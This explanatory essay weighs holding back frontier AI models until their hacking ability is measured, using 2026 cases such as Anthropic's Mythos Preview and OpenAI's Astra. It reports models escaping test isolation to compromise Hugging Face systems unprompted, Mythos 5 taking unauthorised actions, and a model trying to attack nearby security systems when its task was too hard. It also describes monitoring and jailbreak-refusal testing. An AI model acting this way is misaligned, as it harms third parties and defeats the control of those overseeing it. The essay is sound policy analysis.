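# Should frontier AI releases be paused to measure hacking ability, and what would measurement require?

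## What does it mean to hold back an AI model until its hacking ability is measured?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models and offer them to the public as chatbots or as services that other software can call. Some of the newest can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Offensive cyber capability is the usual term for what a model can do towards breaking into computer systems, alone or with a person.

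Holding back an AI model until its hacking ability is measured means keeping a finished model from the public while testers measure how well it can attack computer systems, and only then deciding who may use it and under what protections. Developers have done something close to this. In 2026, Anthropic held back its model Mythos Preview, and OpenAI held back Astra. People who agree that the ability is dangerous still disagree about whether waiting helps and what would count as a measurement.

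### Flaws, exploits and zero-days

Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million households the same front-door lock, and its bolt slips under the right pressure. That fault is a vulnerability, and a tool that makes the bolt slip every time is an exploit. The fault is called a zero-day as long as the manufacturer does not know about it, because the manufacturer has had zero days to repair it.

Software follows the same pattern. Its maintainers fix a flaw by publishing a corrected version, called a patch, but every owner has to install it, and an exploit keeps working against those who haven't. The danger is greater with software in one respect, because a burglar has to walk to each door, while an attacker can try one exploit against thousands of machines remotely.

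Security specialists call the ability to find software flaws dual-use, because the work of finding a flaw is the same whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a model that can identify a vulnerability helps an attacker to exploit it and a defender to patch it first. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last.

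A developer therefore cannot withhold a model's hacking ability from attackers without also withholding it from defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking functions, it acknowledged that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own defences.

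### From training to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment covers very different degrees of openness, so discussing delay requires dividing it further.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and its own automated agents | All access, unless someone steals the model's files |
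| Outside testing | Government testers and independent specialists | Access, though testers keep what they have learned |
| Limited preview | A small group of chosen organisations | Access, but not the work users have already done with the model |
| General access | Subscribers and software developers | Access, at a high cost to customers, but not the work already done |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Nothing |

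Weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its release is final because the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove refusals or retrain the model for their own purposes. Before the weights are released, the model runs on computers that the developer controls or supervises, so the developer can add a filter, close an account or switch the service off. These measures only partly reverse a release, because a user who has already obtained a working exploit still has it after the account is closed.

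In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps, which can follow each other quickly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first and promised it to paying subscribers "in the coming days". A limited preview helps a developer catch problems only if it lasts long enough for them to appear.

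Models can also cause harm before they are released. During OpenAI's own hacking tests in 2026, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. Delaying release would not have prevented this, because the models were still inside OpenAI.

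Staged release predates the worry about hacking. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version, explaining in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared malicious uses. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, about nine months after the announcement (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). Some researchers thought the delay was a sensible precaution, while others, MIT Technology Review reported, thought it was a publicity stunt. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many also complained that secrecy made the work harder to replicate and verify, while people in AI policy largely approved. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt the model.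 At the full release OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which could mean either that the delay had worked or that it had been unnecessary.

### Capability thresholds

Developers that intend to hold back dangerous models need a way to identify them. Most use a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer or a government requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what users can get from a model or what it can do by itself.

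A developer could instead base the threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to count but does not always reflect how dangerous a model is, or on the estimated probability and size of the harm, which is closer to what matters but very hard to estimate reliably. The Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds are the most common choice for hacking, as a compromise between the two.

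OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track AI abilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets two levels for hacking ability, and OpenAI has declared that one of its models crossed the higher one.

A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems that are fairly well protected), or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The worry at this level is that there would be many more attacks of a familiar kind.

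A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools, it can discover zero-days of every severity and turn them into "functional" exploits, and can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is that it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from beginning to end, given only a general goal. OpenAI is concerned about a new kind of threat, in which a single person could attack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

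At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it gives outsiders the model, and must protect the model's files during development. At the Critical level, it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be good enough for the Critical level, it must "halt further development".

Neither level forbids release. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 and released it broadly two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). The 2025 framework said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that update as a plan on 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI first warned that Astra might be Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,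 a commentary from April 2025, had already complained that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset score levels and can order longer studies by experts if the scores leave doubt. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence before the company's leadership decides. The group does not have to wait for proof. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, and it tightened its controls on that basis.

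Other companies set different thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum collected in February 2026. Amazon's is met if a moderately skilled person, with the model's help, could discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. One of Meta's covers an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network from beginning to end, and another covers a model finding and exploiting zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them. Google DeepMind's first level requires "sufficient uplift", where uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the best tools otherwise available. Nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. But words such as "sufficient", "significant" and "hardened" have no agreed meaning, so two companies could test the same model and reach different verdicts. Turning any of these phrases into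 a test is harder still.

A developer may have little time between one of OpenAI's levels and the next. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a set of self-contained hacking tasks with checkable answers. By November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had reached 76%. In December, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was planning as though each new model might be High. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High, and Astra was designated Critical less than seven months later.

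### Four things called a pause

Public argument about "pausing AI" runs together several measures that differ in what stops and in what would let it start again.

A training pause stops the making of a model. OpenAI imposed a partial one in the summer of 2026 to secure its research systems and improve monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. For two weeks, it suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI proposed a standing requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning.

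A company can also restrict what its own staff and agents do with a model. On 7 August OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, but continued other work on the model.

Holding back a model until its hacking ability is measured means delaying its public release while testers find out how good it is at breaking into systems. Training and internal work can continue. The delay can have an end date, because testers can estimate how long their tests will take.

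The remaining measure is to delay release until protections are ready. During the delay, the developer may build safeguards around the model, or give defenders early access so they can patch their software before attackers get the same help. This delay has no natural end date, because filters may keep failing under attack and owners of old software may take years to install a patch, if they ever do.

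Holding back an AI model until its hacking ability is measured chiefly means delaying release for testing, but in practice the delay tends to last until safeguards are ready. Under a framework like OpenAI's, a result of High or Critical requires safeguards before release, so a bad result on the last day of testing prolongs the delay. Testing can also create repair work. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was measuring Astra's ability to write exploits, the model discovered and used two zero-days, which the company then had to report to the software's maintainers.

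Developers also have good reason to measure a model's abilities and strengthen its safeguards at the same time, because doing so shortens the delay. OpenAI has committed to starting work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. In August 2026, it tested Astra's abilities and strengthened the model's protections during the same few weeks. The length of a delay is therefore weak evidence of how long measurement takes.

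A rule that required only measurement would allow a developer to find that its model was Critical and release it the next day without further protection. If the rule also required adequate safeguards, testers would have to measure both the model's ability to attack and the safeguards' ability to contain it, and somebody would have to decide how much containment is enough.

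## What is the case for measuring before release?

The case for measuring a model's hacking ability before its release rests on five claims:

1. A new model can be much better at hacking than its predecessor.
2. Attackers make use of a new tool soon after they get it.
3. A developer cannot fully undo a release.
4. Safeguards have to match what the model can do.
5. The developer knows more about the model than the public does.

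If hacking ability can jump from one model to the next, developers need to test every new model because results from the last one may not apply. If misuse also comes quickly and nobody can undo a release, they need to test before release. The developer can then use the result to decide how strong the safeguards should be, and publishing it would give outsiders information they otherwise lack. Delay also has drawbacks, so it matters how far each of these claims is true.

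### How sharply ability rises

By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos Preview turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while the company's previous leading model had managed two. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security by the security specialist Bruce Schneier with David Lie, gives this comparison.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, provides independent evidence. In April it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. UK AISI has since built harder simulations, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results on the hardest, Zero Energy. This is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model can attempt a whole multi-step attack. It has stronger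 defences than the April network, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the cyber range Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that UK AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. The typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

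UK AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These conditions make the result a poor guide to whether a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. They matter less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, if it faced the same conditions. Counting only completed attacks can exaggerate a jump in ability, because a model that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first.

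Some specialists doubt that Mythos Preview was such a large advance. According to Schneier on Security, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public. That weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was unique, although a flaw is easier to find once someone has said roughly where it is. Even if ability rises more smoothly than these figures suggest, nobody could have predicted Astra's result on Zero Energy from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures.

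### How soon misuse follows, and how much harm it has done

Specialists disagreed in 2026 about how much AI was adding to cybercrime. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that the spread of such hacking abilities could have severe consequences. A month later, Reuters interviewed cybersecurity professionals, many of whom were less worried, for a report that Insurance Journal published as *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

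Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called the model a real advance but thought the alarm went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than they could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said most threats still did not rely on AI.

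Attackers have exploited only 5 to 6% of known vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, so a sharp rise in newly found flaws need not bring a matching rise in attacks. That pattern might change, according to the same analysis, because Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into a working attack by itself, potentially within hours of finding it. This used to take experts a lot of time.

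Hackers had also begun to misuse AI. In 2025 Anthropic exposed Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. On 11 May 2026 Google said it had caught a major criminal group that had used AI to find a zero-day vulnerability and was planning to exploit it on a mass scale. In August, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written tools against the controllers that run pumps and other industrial equipment. The agencies called this "an active threat", though the attackers they described were still scouting targets and building tools (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

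The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, changed its assessment in the autumn. In late September, one of its senior officials warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders for the time being. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that there had been no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's head predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts still had not seen exploitation increase in step with the number of known flaws.

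Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used software that lets AI models carry out many steps of a break-in by themselves, combined with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. According to the agency's account in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but exploited no new kinds of weakness. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

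In Japan, companies must report personal data breaches to the privacy regulator within days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The total for September was 303, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

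*Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes an attack on a cloud provider that disabled services for 495 companies and local authorities and took down the website of a prefecture's police headquarters. AI's role in the surge is less certain than the damage. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI, and one expert told Sim and Teo that recent incidents "appear" to involve it.

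The number of reports may also have grown faster than the number of attacks, because one break-in at a shared supplier can affect hundreds of organisations. A break-in at Arcadia, a Japanese supplier, affected nearly 800.

On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described AI-automated campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. (The US government officially calls AI "super intelligence", under an order from President Trump.) Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were. ThreatRoundup's *FBI*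 (2026) reports that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

The autumn reports undercut any suggestion that the threat was only hype. Familiar attacks can do a great deal of damage when they take little enough effort to try against everyone, and OpenAI's High threshold covers this kind of growth in scale. But the reports do not show that the practitioners were wrong in May. Reuters had found them doubtful that access to a model like Mythos Preview would *immediately* give criminals new powers, and the rise that the NCSC described began about five months after Anthropic's announcement. A rise in AI-assisted attacks also does not prove an equal rise in attacks overall, since some criminals may have switched to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway.

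The best evidence of how quickly attackers adopt new tools comes from ARTEX, an open-source tool that tests a network's defences by attacking it. ARTEX is a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and a way of working. ThreatRoundup says ARTEX came out in July 2026 and that the FBI found malicious use dating back to at least August. So attackers needed only weeks to adopt a useful free tool.

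However, none of these reports traces the autumn rise to the release of a particular frontier model. Holding back the newest models would have done little against criminals who were using cheap open ones. Any such link is also hard to study because attackers choose which models to use. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's misuse data had used AI to write malware. But Anthropic sees only how its own models are used, and more sophisticated attackers may use other models to avoid being watched.

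### What a release makes permanent

ARTEX also shows how little a developer can do once software is public, because the tool kept spreading after the original was removed. ThreatRoundup reports that ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, where it had been hosted, on 8 October. A search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 exposed control pages for the tool, and 7,596 of these first appeared after the takedown. Some of the pages belonged to researchers and others with legitimate reasons to run it.

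Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model once it is released, and even a limited release can reach people it wasn't meant for. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors when only about 50 organisations were supposed to have it.

A sceptic could reply that hacking ability will spread whatever one developer does. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, describes Mythos Preview as part of "a capability class that is likely to diffuse" rather than a single model that anyone can contain. Just Security accepts that restricting release "only buys time", because other US companies were likely to develop similar abilities and Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months. On this view, it matters less that a release is permanent, because most of the harm would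 come a little later anyway.

A delay can still be worthwhile. The NCSC forecast that the release of capable open-source models would probably make attack tools easier to build (NCSC's assessment of the threat to 2027), so a later release gives defenders more time to prepare. At best, delay prevents part of the harm, and how much it prevents depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

### Matching safeguards to ability

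Anthropic said it would not release models like Mythos Preview widely until it had made progress on safeguards that detect and block their most dangerous outputs. If a developer put the strictest safeguards on every model instead of measuring each one, defenders would lose help even from models that pose little danger.

Choosing the right level of safeguards is difficult because a model's ability depends partly on its user. Schneier on Security suggests that Mythos Preview is probably weakest on software unlike the code it learned from, such as the programs inside medical devices and industrial equipment. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise, so safeguards based on what the model achieves alone might be too weak.

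The NCSC's finding about good security practice suggests putting the effort into protecting computer systems and worrying less about the models. Large companies can do much of this work, but schools, hospitals and utilities often cannot afford it, Just Security notes, and some run old systems for which no patches exist.

### What the public cannot see

Schneier on Security complains that Anthropic gave the public "a highlight reel" and little basis for judging its decision. Anthropic did not say how often Mythos Preview reported flaws that did not exist. That rate matters because if a model produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them, and a criminal without those skills would gain much less from the model.

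Developers also have commercial reasons to describe their models as powerful. Insurance Journal notes that the reaction to Mythos Preview raised Anthropic's stature as well as the perceived threat. A company might also play down a danger that would delay a profitable release. Testing helps with either problem only if outsiders can check the results.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that qualified third parties test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He also proposes that governments be able to block releases that pose unacceptable risks, as aviation regulators can with unsafe aircraft. He concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic previously supported only disclosure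 rules for that reason, but Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding ones.

### When a test is worth its cost

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these claims fit together. The units could be any measure of harm. Suppose developers finish 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model as it is causes a loss of 100, and holding it back prevents half of that. Holding back any model causes a loss of 10, and testing one causes a loss of 2. The test also wrongly flags one in ten harmless models.

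A good test catches 80% of the dangerous models, or 16 of the 20. Holding those back averts a loss of 16 × 50 = 800. The test also flags 8 of the 80 harmless models, so the developers hold back 24 models at a cost of 240. Testing all 100 costs another 200, which brings the total to 440. A weak test that catches only 30% of the dangerous models averts a loss of 300 and costs 340. Dividing by 100 gives the figures for each model:

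| Policy | Loss averted | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model untested | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold every model untested | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Test, catching 80% of dangerous models | 8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Test, catching 30% of dangerous models | 3 | 3.4 | −0.4 |

The good test has a net benefit because it lets developers release most of the harmless models without delay. Delaying every model does as much good as harm, and using the weak test is worse than doing nothing.

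The answer also depends on the other numbers. If rivals catch up so quickly that holding back a dangerous model averts only a quarter of the loss, even the good test averts a loss of 4 but causes a loss of 4.4. If half of all new models are dangerous, holding back every new model has a net benefit of 15, compared with 13.5 for using the good test. In that case, testing is less useful for deciding whether to hold a model back, though developers still need it to choose safeguards.

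With the original numbers, a test is worthwhile only if it catches more than 35% of dangerous models. Even a test that catches 80% of them has no net benefit if it also flags 55% or more of harmless models. The calculation favors weak tests because it assumes that a missed model does no more harm than it would have done without testing. If a developer trusted a false pass and loosened its safeguards, the loss would be larger. The case for delay therefore depends on the quality of the test, and a developer that does not know the test's error rates cannot tell whether waiting for the result is worthwhile.

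## What have companies gained when they held models back?

Holding back a model gives people time, and the benefit depends on how they use it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he now wants developers to take the time to make them safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have.

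Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back in 2026, but not always at the same stage of development. Anthropic kept a finished model from the public in the spring. OpenAI did the same in August and also suspended some of its training. In November, Anthropic put off starting to train a new model.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, because it feared the model's hacking ability. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that no AI company had taken this approach with a new model before. Members of the programme, called Project Glasswing, were to use the model for defence while attackers still had nothing comparable.

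Amodei later said the hold lasted four months. In October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, publicly criticised Anthropic's conduct. Amodei replied with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic first had "Mythos-class" models in February and did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

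Anthropic had the ability for four months without offering it to the public. Holding the model back probably accounts for only part of that time, because a developer always needs some time to test a finished model and prepare it for sale. The general release came on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement (Bloomberg, 2026).

The public did not get the model that Anthropic had withheld, although The Next Web's timeline of the company's year says it "released that model anyway". Bloomberg describes the June release as a different version that gave users no access to the hacking abilities. Anthropic launched two models. The public got Fable 5, which the company called "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use", as Gizmodo reports, while Glasswing members got Mythos 5. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, an issue of the AI safety newsletter AISN,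 says Mythos 5 was the version without the safeguards, and that Anthropic thought it too great a cyber risk for public release.

Anthropic therefore ended the delay without deciding that the public could safely have Mythos's full hacking ability. It used safeguards to keep the public from using that ability, and continued to give selected defenders access to it. AISN points out that if users can easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 could be a national security risk too. The US government had the new models suspended later in June.

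The hold gave Anthropic time to build those safeguards. It is harder to establish how much the hold helped defenders. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan reports in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) that Amodei said the four months let many companies strengthen their systems in time. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because companies seldom publish the repairs they make to their own networks. More concretely, the Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026) that Mythos found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

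Finding a flaw helps defenders only once somebody fixes it, and the figure of 271 does not show how many flaws Firefox's maintainers fixed during the hold. The next capable model may find any that remain unfixed. A researcher with early access told Reuters in May that the hard part is checking and fixing bugs, so more staff and money for repairs might have helped defenders as much as a longer hold.

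The April announcement also served as a warning. Gizmodo reports that British officials and financial leaders rushed to draw up a plan of action, and cites the New York Times as saying that Mythos helped change the Trump administration's hands-off policy on AI. In the week before Fable's release, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release. But an ordinary launch of such a capable model might have caused the same alarm, so withholding it deserves only part of the credit.

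Amodei wrote that by holding Mythos back, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, the company said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits. That was eight months after Anthropic first had the ability, so the four-month hold used up about half of its lead over this rival.

Measurement explains little of the delay. Anthropic already considered the model dangerous when it announced the restriction in April, and it then waited for safeguards. Measurement accounts for at most some of the weeks between February and April.

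### Astra

OpenAI's delay of Astra began with a measurement. In early August, a few days of internal tests, along with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it told the public the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its testing before any release and slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

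OpenAI was already slowing its research for another reason. It explained on 18 August that, after the Hugging Face incident in July, it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Astra was not involved in the incident, but the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that followed also covered some of its training.

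The two causes of delay overlapped, so it helps to set the measuring and the protecting side by side:

| Date in 2026 | Measuring Astra | Protecting Astra and OpenAI's systems |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | | Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning |
| 6–7 August | First tests cannot rule out Critical | Internal work on Astra stops where it does not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Tests continue | Many research tasks and the largest training run still on hold |
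| 28 August | | The largest training run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI judges Astra Critical | OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | | Broad release, with the strongest hacking functions restricted |

Measurement took about 25 days from the first warning to the conclusion. OpenAI ran public and private tests, built a new test from recently disclosed flaws in case the older tests had appeared in Astra's training data, and had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system.

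This work may have barely delayed the release. OpenAI says it held Astra back while it strengthened and tested its protections. The company had been planning for a Critical model since 7 August, so it had already begun most of what the September verdict required. More testing could have shortened the delay only if it had cleared the model. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell exactly how much time each step added, because the company announced the verdict and its approval of the safeguards in the same post, and its posts that summer do not give the original launch date. Government review may also have added to the delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both had to go through a voluntary federal review whose details were not public.

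By September OpenAI could report better protections for Astra than for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse, which were about one in twelve in this test. The company also checked whether a model would attack nearby security systems when its assigned task was too hard. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

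The delay cannot fully explain these figures, because they compare two different models and OpenAI describes Astra's better alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developer intends) as the culmination of several long-running projects. The company's new monitoring is more plausibly a result of the summer's work. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal uses it thought most risky. From 7 August it monitored Astra whenever the model used tools, and staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false.

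OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A freeze on internal work also stops safety research that needs the same computers. OpenAI tried to limit this by moving its safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first.

At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Other defenders were to get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt even tasks with no obvious connection to security. Like Anthropic in June, OpenAI ended the delay by giving the public and approved defenders different levels of access.

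### Anthropic's summer pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Security problems can also delay measurement. Anthropic reported two incidents in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, and paused training unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

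Gizmodo reports that Anthropic also "paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models" and did not say when they would resume. It paused its internal tests only briefly. If a law had required outsiders to measure every new model's hacking ability before release, Anthropic could not have released even a harmless model until the external evaluations resumed.

OpenAI later shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its alignment rather than its hacking ability, and went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

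Poor alignment is more dangerous in a model that can hack. According to OpenAI's post about the first Astra, such a model could cause severe damage if a malicious person used it or if it took harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Refusing a criminal's requests doesn't prevent the second danger. A rule based only on a model's capabilities might have allowed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, provided that OpenAI had adequate safeguards against misuse.

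### Anthropic's November announcement

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on slowing down, and news organisations disagreed about whether his company, Anthropic, had delayed a model's training or its release. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was putting off training by at least six weeks, as did a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote in CyberScoop that the company was delaying the model's public release, giving researchers six more weeks to develop protections. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported a pause in releases, though the summary doesn't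 mention six weeks.

Both delays were real, but the six weeks apply to training. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive announces a number of voluntary steps, and the reports quote him on at least three separate delays:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of making a model. The company wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights from theft.
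- It had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which pushed back some launches, because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. These are programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm.
- It had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Johnson quotes the passage about releases but pairs it with the six-week figure, which refers to pretraining. The quoted passage does not say how long the release pause lasted. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) shows how easily the two can be confused, since it opens by describing a delayed release and then describes a delay in training in the next sentence.

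Anthropic's pretraining delay is a mild training pause. There was no finished model to test for hacking ability, and Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers kept access to all of Anthropic's current models. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

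It is too early to know what Anthropic has gained. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Nolan, it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Moving these staff may matter more than the six weeks, which would achieve little if the same people carried on with their usual work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it to help improve future ones. For a significantly more powerful model, Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

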